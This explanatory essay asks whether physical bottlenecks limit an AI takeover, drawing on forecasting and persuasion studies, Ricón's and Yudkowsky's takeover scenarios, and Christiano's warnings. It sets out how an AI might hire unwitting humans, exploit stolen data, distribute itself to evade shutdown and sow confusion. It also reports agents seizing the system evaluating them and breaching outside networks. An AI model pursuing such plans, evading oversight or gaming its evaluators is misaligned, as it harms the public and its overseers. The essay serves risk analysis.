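If two governments trusted the same forecast of a war between them, they would have one less reason to fight. But in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the error in these forecasts cannot be removed and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy.

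Suppose all the available information implies that a government has a 70% chance of falling. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 on questions like this, and nobody can do better without more information. One who says 60% will average 0.22. It would take about 340 independent questions to distinguish that difference clearly from luck, so one correctly predicted election is almost no evidence of skill.

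Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems. That summer, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the Metaculus Cup, and a newer version came fourth in the autumn cup. On ForecastBench, a separate test where lower scores are better, the best language model scored 0.101 in October 2025, while a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters scored 0.081. The organisers projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026.

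AI had therefore overtaken most individual entrants by early 2026. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they compared AI with trained teams. But much stronger models have appeared since, and if AI gained a large, lasting lead over such teams, that would show that people had not been close to the limit. Even then, the lead might come from better information rather than better reasoning, since an AI can read local newspapers in fifty languages every morning, which no human team does.

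Negotiators can sometimes reach a deal without a forecast. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* pointed out that nobody needs to predict the weather if their plan works in any weather. For example, two countries that disagree about future oil prices can sign a contract in which payments rise and fall with the price. They can't write a similar contract based on their odds of winning a war, because they would have to fight the war to find out who was right.

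### AI as negotiator and mediator

In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI that played Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate in private, then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero combined a language model with a program that planned moves and predicted what others would do. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

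In a 2024 study, Cicero played two dozen more games of the board game Diplomacy and consistently outplayed people. The researchers thought it won mainly through better strategy and was still poor at deception and persuasion, so its success may not show that AI can negotiate. The game is also much simpler than real diplomacy, because everyone can see the board, the rules define winning, and no player has to get an agreement through parliament.

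In a later contest organised at MIT, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which held about 180,000 negotiations with one another. Warm agents did well overall and reached more agreements, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. A country could therefore use AI to reach more agreements, or to push for a larger share at the risk of reaching no agreement.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024, acted as a mediator. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, predicted how each member would rank them, and revised the best one in response to the group's criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were not professionals,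 and nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement. Two governments might likewise endorse the same statement about peace without resolving their dispute over territory.

Even a perfect mediator would fail some of the time. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile deal if a buyer and a seller keep their price limits secret, either can walk away, and no outsider subsidises them. Suppose the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best possible mediator approves a deal only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's, because approving more deals would give both sides too much reason to lie. About 44% of worthwhile deals then fall through, and about 16% of the possible gains are lost.

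An AI could get around this result if it could check what each side said. For example, it might compare a government's claims about its missiles with satellite images, or inspect secret records and reveal only whether the government had broken a treaty limit. Such checks would also make some promises more credible, since cheats would expect to be caught sooner. But both governments would have to let the AI see the records, and someone would still have to punish the cheat.

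### Can AI change people's minds?

*The hard problems for superintelligence* allows one possible exception to its list, which is that AI might become superhuman at persuasion. There is now good evidence that it has, at least in written conversations between strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

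In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They compared each persuader's effect with that of a non-political conversation. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to champion debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

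| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let debaters see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It did not significantly improve their results. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

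AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The human persuaders had to type everything during the conversation, so they might narrow the gap if they could paste in prepared answers.

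Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment is only weak evidence against their prediction, because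 giving away part of £1 takes very little sacrifice.

### From minds to institutions

Teslo, the geneticist who doubts that AI alone will speed up clinical trials, describes a dinner conversation with someone from an AI company. She used housing as an example of a problem intelligence would not solve. People have known how to build better homes for decades, she said, yet housing is more expensive than ever because it depends on political will. He replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on several tests. She remained unconvinced, though she says she doesn't know how much of her doubt is wishful thinking.

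The experiments support his claim about debaters, at least in text, but they don't show that persuasion would get homes built. Suppose a proposed block of 100 flats would be worth $20,000 to each future tenant and would cost each of 200 neighbours $5,000 in lost views and parking. The tenants would gain $2 million and the neighbours would lose $1 million, so both groups would benefit if the tenants paid the neighbours $1.5 million. But most of the future tenants live elsewhere and don't know that they will ever want one of the flats. An AI could easily persuade them to support the project, but they can't vote in the neighbourhood and nobody negotiates for them, so their support wouldn't change the outcome.

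The AI could try to persuade the neighbours instead. If it convinced half of those who objected, a local vote might go the other way. But a few determined opponents can often delay a project in court, and the people who decide may have reasons that arguments can't change. A councillor who agrees with every point may still vote no because she expects to lose her seat if she votes yes. In the US Senate, 34 of the 100 members can block a treaty even if most of the country supports it.

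Changing who makes a decision can matter more than persuading the people involved. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land, after an independent panel reviewed the plan for the whole city. Building permits roughly doubled within five years. This supports Teslo's view that politics had been holding back construction, though politics does not explain all of the high cost of housing. American builders, for instance, are less productive than they were in 1970. The Auckland reform also shows that political obstacles can be overcome, and AI might help reformers find similar ways of making decisions and argue for them.

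The AI employee's case is stronger for close elections. *The hard problems for superintelligence* mentions an interview in which Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, said a superintelligent AI could of course have changed the result of the 2024 US presidential election. Kamala Harris would have won if about 115,000 of Donald Trump's voters, split in the right proportions between Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, had switched to her. Even a small effect could be enough if it reached enough undecided people shortly before they voted.

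Reaching voters would be the hard part. A million 14-minute conversations would take 233,000 hours and cost about £33 million at the £140 an hour that canvassers earned in the study. An AI could hold all of these conversations in one evening for far less, but a million voters would each have to give up 14 minutes. The people in the experiments were paid for their time, whereas most voters would be unpaid and could close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that friends, or doctors writing to their patients, may be more persuasive than the strangers they tested.

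### When every side has the same AI

If two campaigns used equally good AI to persuade the same voters, much of their influence might cancel out. The result would then depend on who had the better case, more money or more loyal supporters, much as it does now. The more truthful campaign would not necessarily win, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that supply the AI could still have great power, because they can decide which positions it will argue for. More hopefully, they also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer opponents.

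Sharing an AI could help diplomacy by bringing two governments' forecasts closer together. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, says that fully rational people with the same information should agree on the odds. Two governments that gave the same model the same files would therefore get roughly the same forecast. But each would give its own copy secrets that it kept from the other government, and might also ask for help with its bluffs. Their forecasts could then differ as much as before, and each government might trust its own more because it came from a better adviser.

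Decisions may even take longer when everyone has AI. In 2025 a British service called Objector began offering residents AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. Developers can use AI to answer the objections, and officials can use it to summarise both. Councillors still have to decide, and whoever loses can use AI to draft an appeal.

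## Whether the need for physical action limits an AI takeover

Residents can delay a block of flats because builders generally obey the law, but an AI trying to seize power would not ask for their consent. It also might not need a new factory or ten years of experiments. Kelly did not consider this possibility when he concluded that because thinkism doesn't work, "you can relax." His examples on The Technium of what a super AI would not deliver instantly were all benefits: personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality.

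Kelly (2017) wrote that the idea of a takeover by superhuman AI assumes, among other things, that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. He may be right to doubt that assumption, but a takeover doesn't depend on it, since an AI might be able to shut down a hospital even if it could never cure cancer.

Slow progress isn't necessarily safe, either. A hostile plan that took two years would fit Kelly's forecast of no instant results, and could still succeed if nobody stopped it.

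In lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defined takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who objected would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He thinks the chance of this would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could. Speaking to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He says no model or historical record supports such numbers, so they are mainly useful as a sign of how worried he is.

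### The nanotechnology scenario

In 2022 Yudkowsky described a hostile version of the mail-order scenario that Kelly had attacked. In this version, somebody who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI mixes the proteins, which form a tiny factory. The factory builds machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. José Luis Ricón's Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?* quotes the description.

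This assumes that such machines are possible and that existing knowledge is enough to design them. Like the 2008 version, it also leaves no time for failed attempts. Yet most of the proteins that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models designed in 2026 failed at the much simpler job of attaching to a target.

In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that this kind of nanotechnology could not build things atom by atom, because a machine's fingers would be too fat to fit where the reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea, replied that his designs had no such fingers and that living cells already build complicated molecules with molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and cannot make materials such as steel. The British physicist Richard Jones argued that gears and levers copied from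 large machines may not work at the molecular scale, because surfaces stick together and surrounding molecules constantly knock parts about.

Advanced nanotechnology may still be possible despite these objections. Bacteria copy themselves, and in 2003 researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to remove and replace single silicon atoms. But building a factory is far harder than moving one atom, and the objections give good reason to expect many failures along the way.

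Yudkowsky calls his scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this much and would probably find something better. He is right that refuting one plan doesn't refute the others, but a plan sets a lower bound only if it would work. If the tiny factory needed ten years of experiments, the scenario would set a lower bound only on what an AI could do after ten years.

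An AI might still find a better plan that nobody has thought of. Ricón discusses this possibility using Yudkowsky's term "Vingean uncertainty". For example, a Go player facing DeepMind's AlphaGo can be confident of losing without being able to predict AlphaGo's moves. Ricón accepts this for games and computer code, and expects AI to find surprising ways into computers. He doubts that it extends to the rest of the world, where people already know roughly what the laws of physics allow. AlphaGo could also practise by playing millions of games under the exact rules, which isn't possible for a world takeover.

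### Risk without nanotechnology

Ricón thinks scenarios like Yudkowsky's put people off, and that the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need them. In his version there is no advanced nanotechnology and no science that would radically empower an AI. The AI cannot improve itself very much, and it is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Its only advantages are speed, memory and better planning.

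He asks readers to imagine a company the size of Google whose employees share thoughts directly, remember everything and think a hundred times faster than normal. The company would need no meetings to settle misunderstandings, and it would have no office politics and nobody to leak its plans. He believes such a company could threaten humanity's existence if it had enough time.

Memory would help the AI notice opportunities. If it stole a shop's customer records, it would recognise the customer who helps to control nuclear weapons, while an ordinary hacker might see only names and addresses. Planning would help it act through other people. In one of Ricón's stories, the AI poses as a reclusive engineer with an inheritance and hires an assistant to attend meetings in person. Its company buys parts and builds robots, which eventually run the factory.

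The story depends on online banking, remote work and suppliers who never meet their customers. Ricón says that an AI sent to seventeenth-century London, or a small data centre dropped in the Amazon jungle, could do very little. He concedes that without nanotechnology an AI needs either human cooperation or a large number of general-purpose robots. He isn't sure anyone can develop good robots without trial and error and on-site experts.

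That concedes a lot to Kelly. Thinking a hundred times faster would not make a robot's motors arrive any sooner, and the world's stock of industrial robots was recently doubling about every eight years. "Enough time" could therefore mean many years. Ricón also assumes that AI safety research has failed and that someone has given the system a harmful goal, so his argument shows how a takeover might happen but not how likely it is.

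But some of his assumptions now look too cautious. AI has since begun to speed up AI research, and it has been more persuasive than expert debaters in written conversations, although most of the effect faded within months.

### How much an AI can sense and do

Both sides could make the dispute more precise by asking how much information an AI can receive through its sensors and how much it can change through its actuators. They could then argue about things they can count, such as cameras, robots and passwords, instead of about intelligence in general.

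The blogger billjackson7, in *Interface-bound agents #2*, uses a standard equation from control engineering to separate sensing from thinking:

x̂(t+1) = Ax̂(t) + Bu(t) + L[y(t) − Cx̂(t)]

Here x̂ is the AI's estimate of the state of the world. A describes how the world changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the AI's own action, u. The sensor reading is y, and Cx̂ is the reading the AI expected. The difference between them is the surprise, and L determines how far the AI adjusts its estimate in response. For example, if the AI expects a room to be at 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 24, and L is 0.5, the AI raises its estimate by 2 degrees, to 22.

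A more intelligent AI could have a better A, B, C and L, but it can't work out y without a sensor. In *Interface bound agents #3*, billjackson7 gives the example of an AI that receives sound samples. To capture a vibration, it needs at least two samples per cycle. One sample a second is enough for very slow Morse code, but intelligible speech takes about 8,000 samples a second.

Intelligence can still find information in unexpected places. In 2014, researchers at MIT recovered speech from a silent video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as someone spoke nearby. They still had to collect that information, though, with a camera that took thousands of frames a second.

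The same limit applies to output, since instructions can be sent only as fast as the connection can carry them. The forum post *Some thoughts pointing to slower AI take-off* makes the related argument that reading and writing have very low bandwidth, which might slow AI down.

The need for physical action seems a weak limit on an AI takeover, because directing physical action takes little data. Each position in a protein can hold one of 20 amino acids, so a chain of 100 takes only about 430 bits to specify, and an email can carry thousands of times more. Controlling a robot takes more data. A robot with 50 joints, each needing a 10-bit instruction 100 times a second, would need 50,000 bits a second, which a home internet connection can easily handle.

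How much an AI can do therefore depends less on how much data it sends than on what the recipients do in response. A general can start a war with one word if the army obeys, but even a long and eloquent message has no physical effect if no person or machine acts on it. Counting an AI's sensors and actuators is useful, but the actuators have to include the people, companies and machines that already respond to messages.

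### Why harm can be quicker than construction

Destroying something often takes fewer experiments than building it. Suppose a machine has 100 essential parts, each with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. The builder needs all 100 to be sound, and the chance of that is 37%. A saboteur needs only one flaw, and there is a 63% chance that at least one exists, though he still has to find it.

An attacker also needs consent from fewer people. A company developing a vaccine must show that it is safe in thousands of volunteers and then persuade a regulator to approve it. An attacker can skip both steps but has to work in secret, which can be just as slow.

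Software also gives attackers fast feedback. An AI that learned every ten seconds whether an attempt had worked could make 8,640 attempts in a day, many of them on its own copy of a program, where the owner of the original would not see them. *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*, by Tondapu, recalls that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The companies described unusual conditions, including weakened safeguards, so the incidents are stronger evidence that AI can act outside its test environment than of how often it would.

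Software can also cause physical damage. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, may have destroyed about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. But the plant's control systems were not on the internet, so somebody probably had to carry the worm in. Its makers reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first. An attacker who wants to break a particular machine with software may therefore still need a physical experiment.

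An AI without a body could ask or pay people to do physical work. Ricón mentions a meat company that paid hackers $11 million in 2021 to restore its operations. That would pay 220 people $50,000 each for a year. Christiano expects AI to look for allies as well as employees. Gibbs (2026) quotes him in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* as saying that an AI could "play off humans with conflicting goals."

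However, an AI can't fully rely on people to act for it, because they misunderstand instructions, become suspicious and talk to their friends. AI advice didn't clearly help novices to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks in the 2025 trial, although an AI with money could hire trained staff instead. Even trained staff may fail at unfamiliar work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and didn't care about anyone's consent, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s apparently killed nobody.

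### What a takeover would still need

Doing damage is only part of taking over. An AI that wrecked the electricity grid might cut off its own power, and one that killed everybody would have to run the power stations and maintain its computers itself. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, roughly one every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts but can't replace a broken chip. For new chips, the AI would need the whole supply chain, including Zeiss's mirrors.

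Ricón similarly thinks an AI would not begin by releasing a plague, because at first it would need people to supply its physical resources. The danger of sudden extinction should therefore be lower while machines depend on human workers, at least if the AI wants to survive and understands its situation.

But it is possible to control people while depending on them. Dictators rely on others to grow their food and repair their tanks, and those people do the work because they fear or believe in the dictator. An AI that controlled a government, or that most companies could not do without, might likewise get chips and electricity from people who would rather not supply them.

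The obvious defence is to turn the computers off. Ricón thought this would be easier because large models fit only on powerful machines. GPT-3, for example, needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. If the few companies that own the large data centres kept them secure, an AI would have few places to hide. One of his reviewers pointed to a simulation in which training a large model across eight cities on three continents was at most 3.5 times slower. An AI distributed this way would be harder to switch off, though it would still need a lot of expensive chips.

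Someone would also have to decide to turn them off. Christiano said that during a shutdown the public might not know whether the problem was AI, or a government or company abusing it. Gibbs reports that he thinks an AI could deliberately add to this confusion. That is plausible, since people disagree about the causes of much simpler emergencies. But most governments would not need public agreement to cut off one data centre, if they acted before they depended on it.

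Complicated plans also tend to go wrong, and Ricón himself laughs off a story in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil through a series of events involving cupcakes and a puppy. If a plan has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going as expected, all ten will do so only 35% of the time. A fast AI could make a new plan after each surprise, so speed would probably help it more than foresight. But it would still have to notice the surprise, and a competent opponent would also be changing plans.

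Each failure also gives people a chance to detect the AI. If every failed attempt has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the AI has about a 60% chance of getting through ten failures undetected, but only about an 8% chance of getting through fifty. Physical bottlenecks help most here, because work that requires many failures usually leaves evidence, such as orders, deliveries and puzzled technicians. An AI that expected a more powerful rival to appear soon might also act while it was still likely to fail, which would warn people.

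Noticing a takeover attempt is useful only if people respond. Christiano thinks the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took over the system that was evaluating them, followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, though the agents had not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He says a similar incident with a much more capable model could be hard to recover from. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) expects many people to reject that claim and lists several better endings. The AI might get the score it wanted and lose interest, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice while they could still fix the damage.

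*warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on an effective altruism forum, takes a less hopeful view of the public. It compares AI progress to a racing car, which looks about as fast to a spectator at 150 miles an hour as at 400. People who have read about an alarming AI incident every month may not recognise the one that matters.

### When technology outruns institutions

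Having time to respond helps less if the dangers multiply in the meantime. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

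MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology will speed up while people, elections and parliaments keep their usual pace. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, history would take the same course. They compare the uneven speedup to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. A law that takes two years to pass would then pass after 20 years' worth of new technology.

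Physical bottlenecks should reduce the danger, because they slow dangerous inventions as well as useful ones. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect computer science to accelerate more than drug development, and such uneven progress could speed up attacks more than repairs and defences. If AI made it ten times faster to find weaknesses in the software that runs power grids, engineers might still wait two or three years for each large transformer they had to replace. A vaccine might also take longer to manufacture and deliver than the disease took to spread.

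The imbalance doesn't always favour the attacker. AI can also find and fix faults in software, and a defender can install a fix on millions of computers in a day. Ricón therefore wants more work on cybersecurity, biosecurity and cooperation between the owners of large computers. One of his reviewers, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers beside the road. Ricón agrees that making AI safe would be better, but thinks society needs protection anyway because some people will use AI to do harm. He is probably right, and the work would be useful even if no AI ever tried to take over.

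### Which dangers the bottleneck reduces

| Danger | What it needs | How much physical bottlenecks help |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly nanotechnology within days | New machines that work almost at once | A great deal |
| Sudden extinction, with AI surviving | Robots that can run mines, power stations and chip factories | A great deal, but less as robots improve |
| New biological weapons | Materials, equipment and skilled work | Somewhat |
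| Attacks on connected computers | Access to machines that already exist | Very little |
| AI rule through human followers | People who obey or cooperate | Very little |
| People seizing power with AI | Existing police, armies and officials | Very little |
| Gradual loss of control | Permissions that people grant willingly | Hardly at all |

The need for physical action limits an AI takeover most where the AI would have to create its own means of acting, and least where people have already built or supplied them. Patel says that Christiano expects even a system trained entirely inside a data centre to be very hard for people to compete with or control. Reed's doubts about how much an AI can learn without real practice apply to that claim, especially for robots and war, but much less for hacking, which an AI can practise inside the data centre.

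Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is skeptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, sees little evidence that AI agents act on wishes of their own, and calls for examining the actual routes to disaster. But it also argues that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI even if the software isn't autonomous. A government that already has an army can use it for physical action and does not have to wait for robots.

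People could lose control of AI gradually, without an attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, summarises an argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that increasingly capable AI will absorb people's power instead of adding to it. Tondapu gives everyday examples. An AI personal assistant starts by reading a calendar, and later gets permission to send emails and make payments. A bank's system starts by flagging suspicious transactions, and later freezes accounts. Each permission saves somebody time, and taking it back would mean hiring people to do the work again. This process could take decades and still leave people unable to overrule the systems they depend on.
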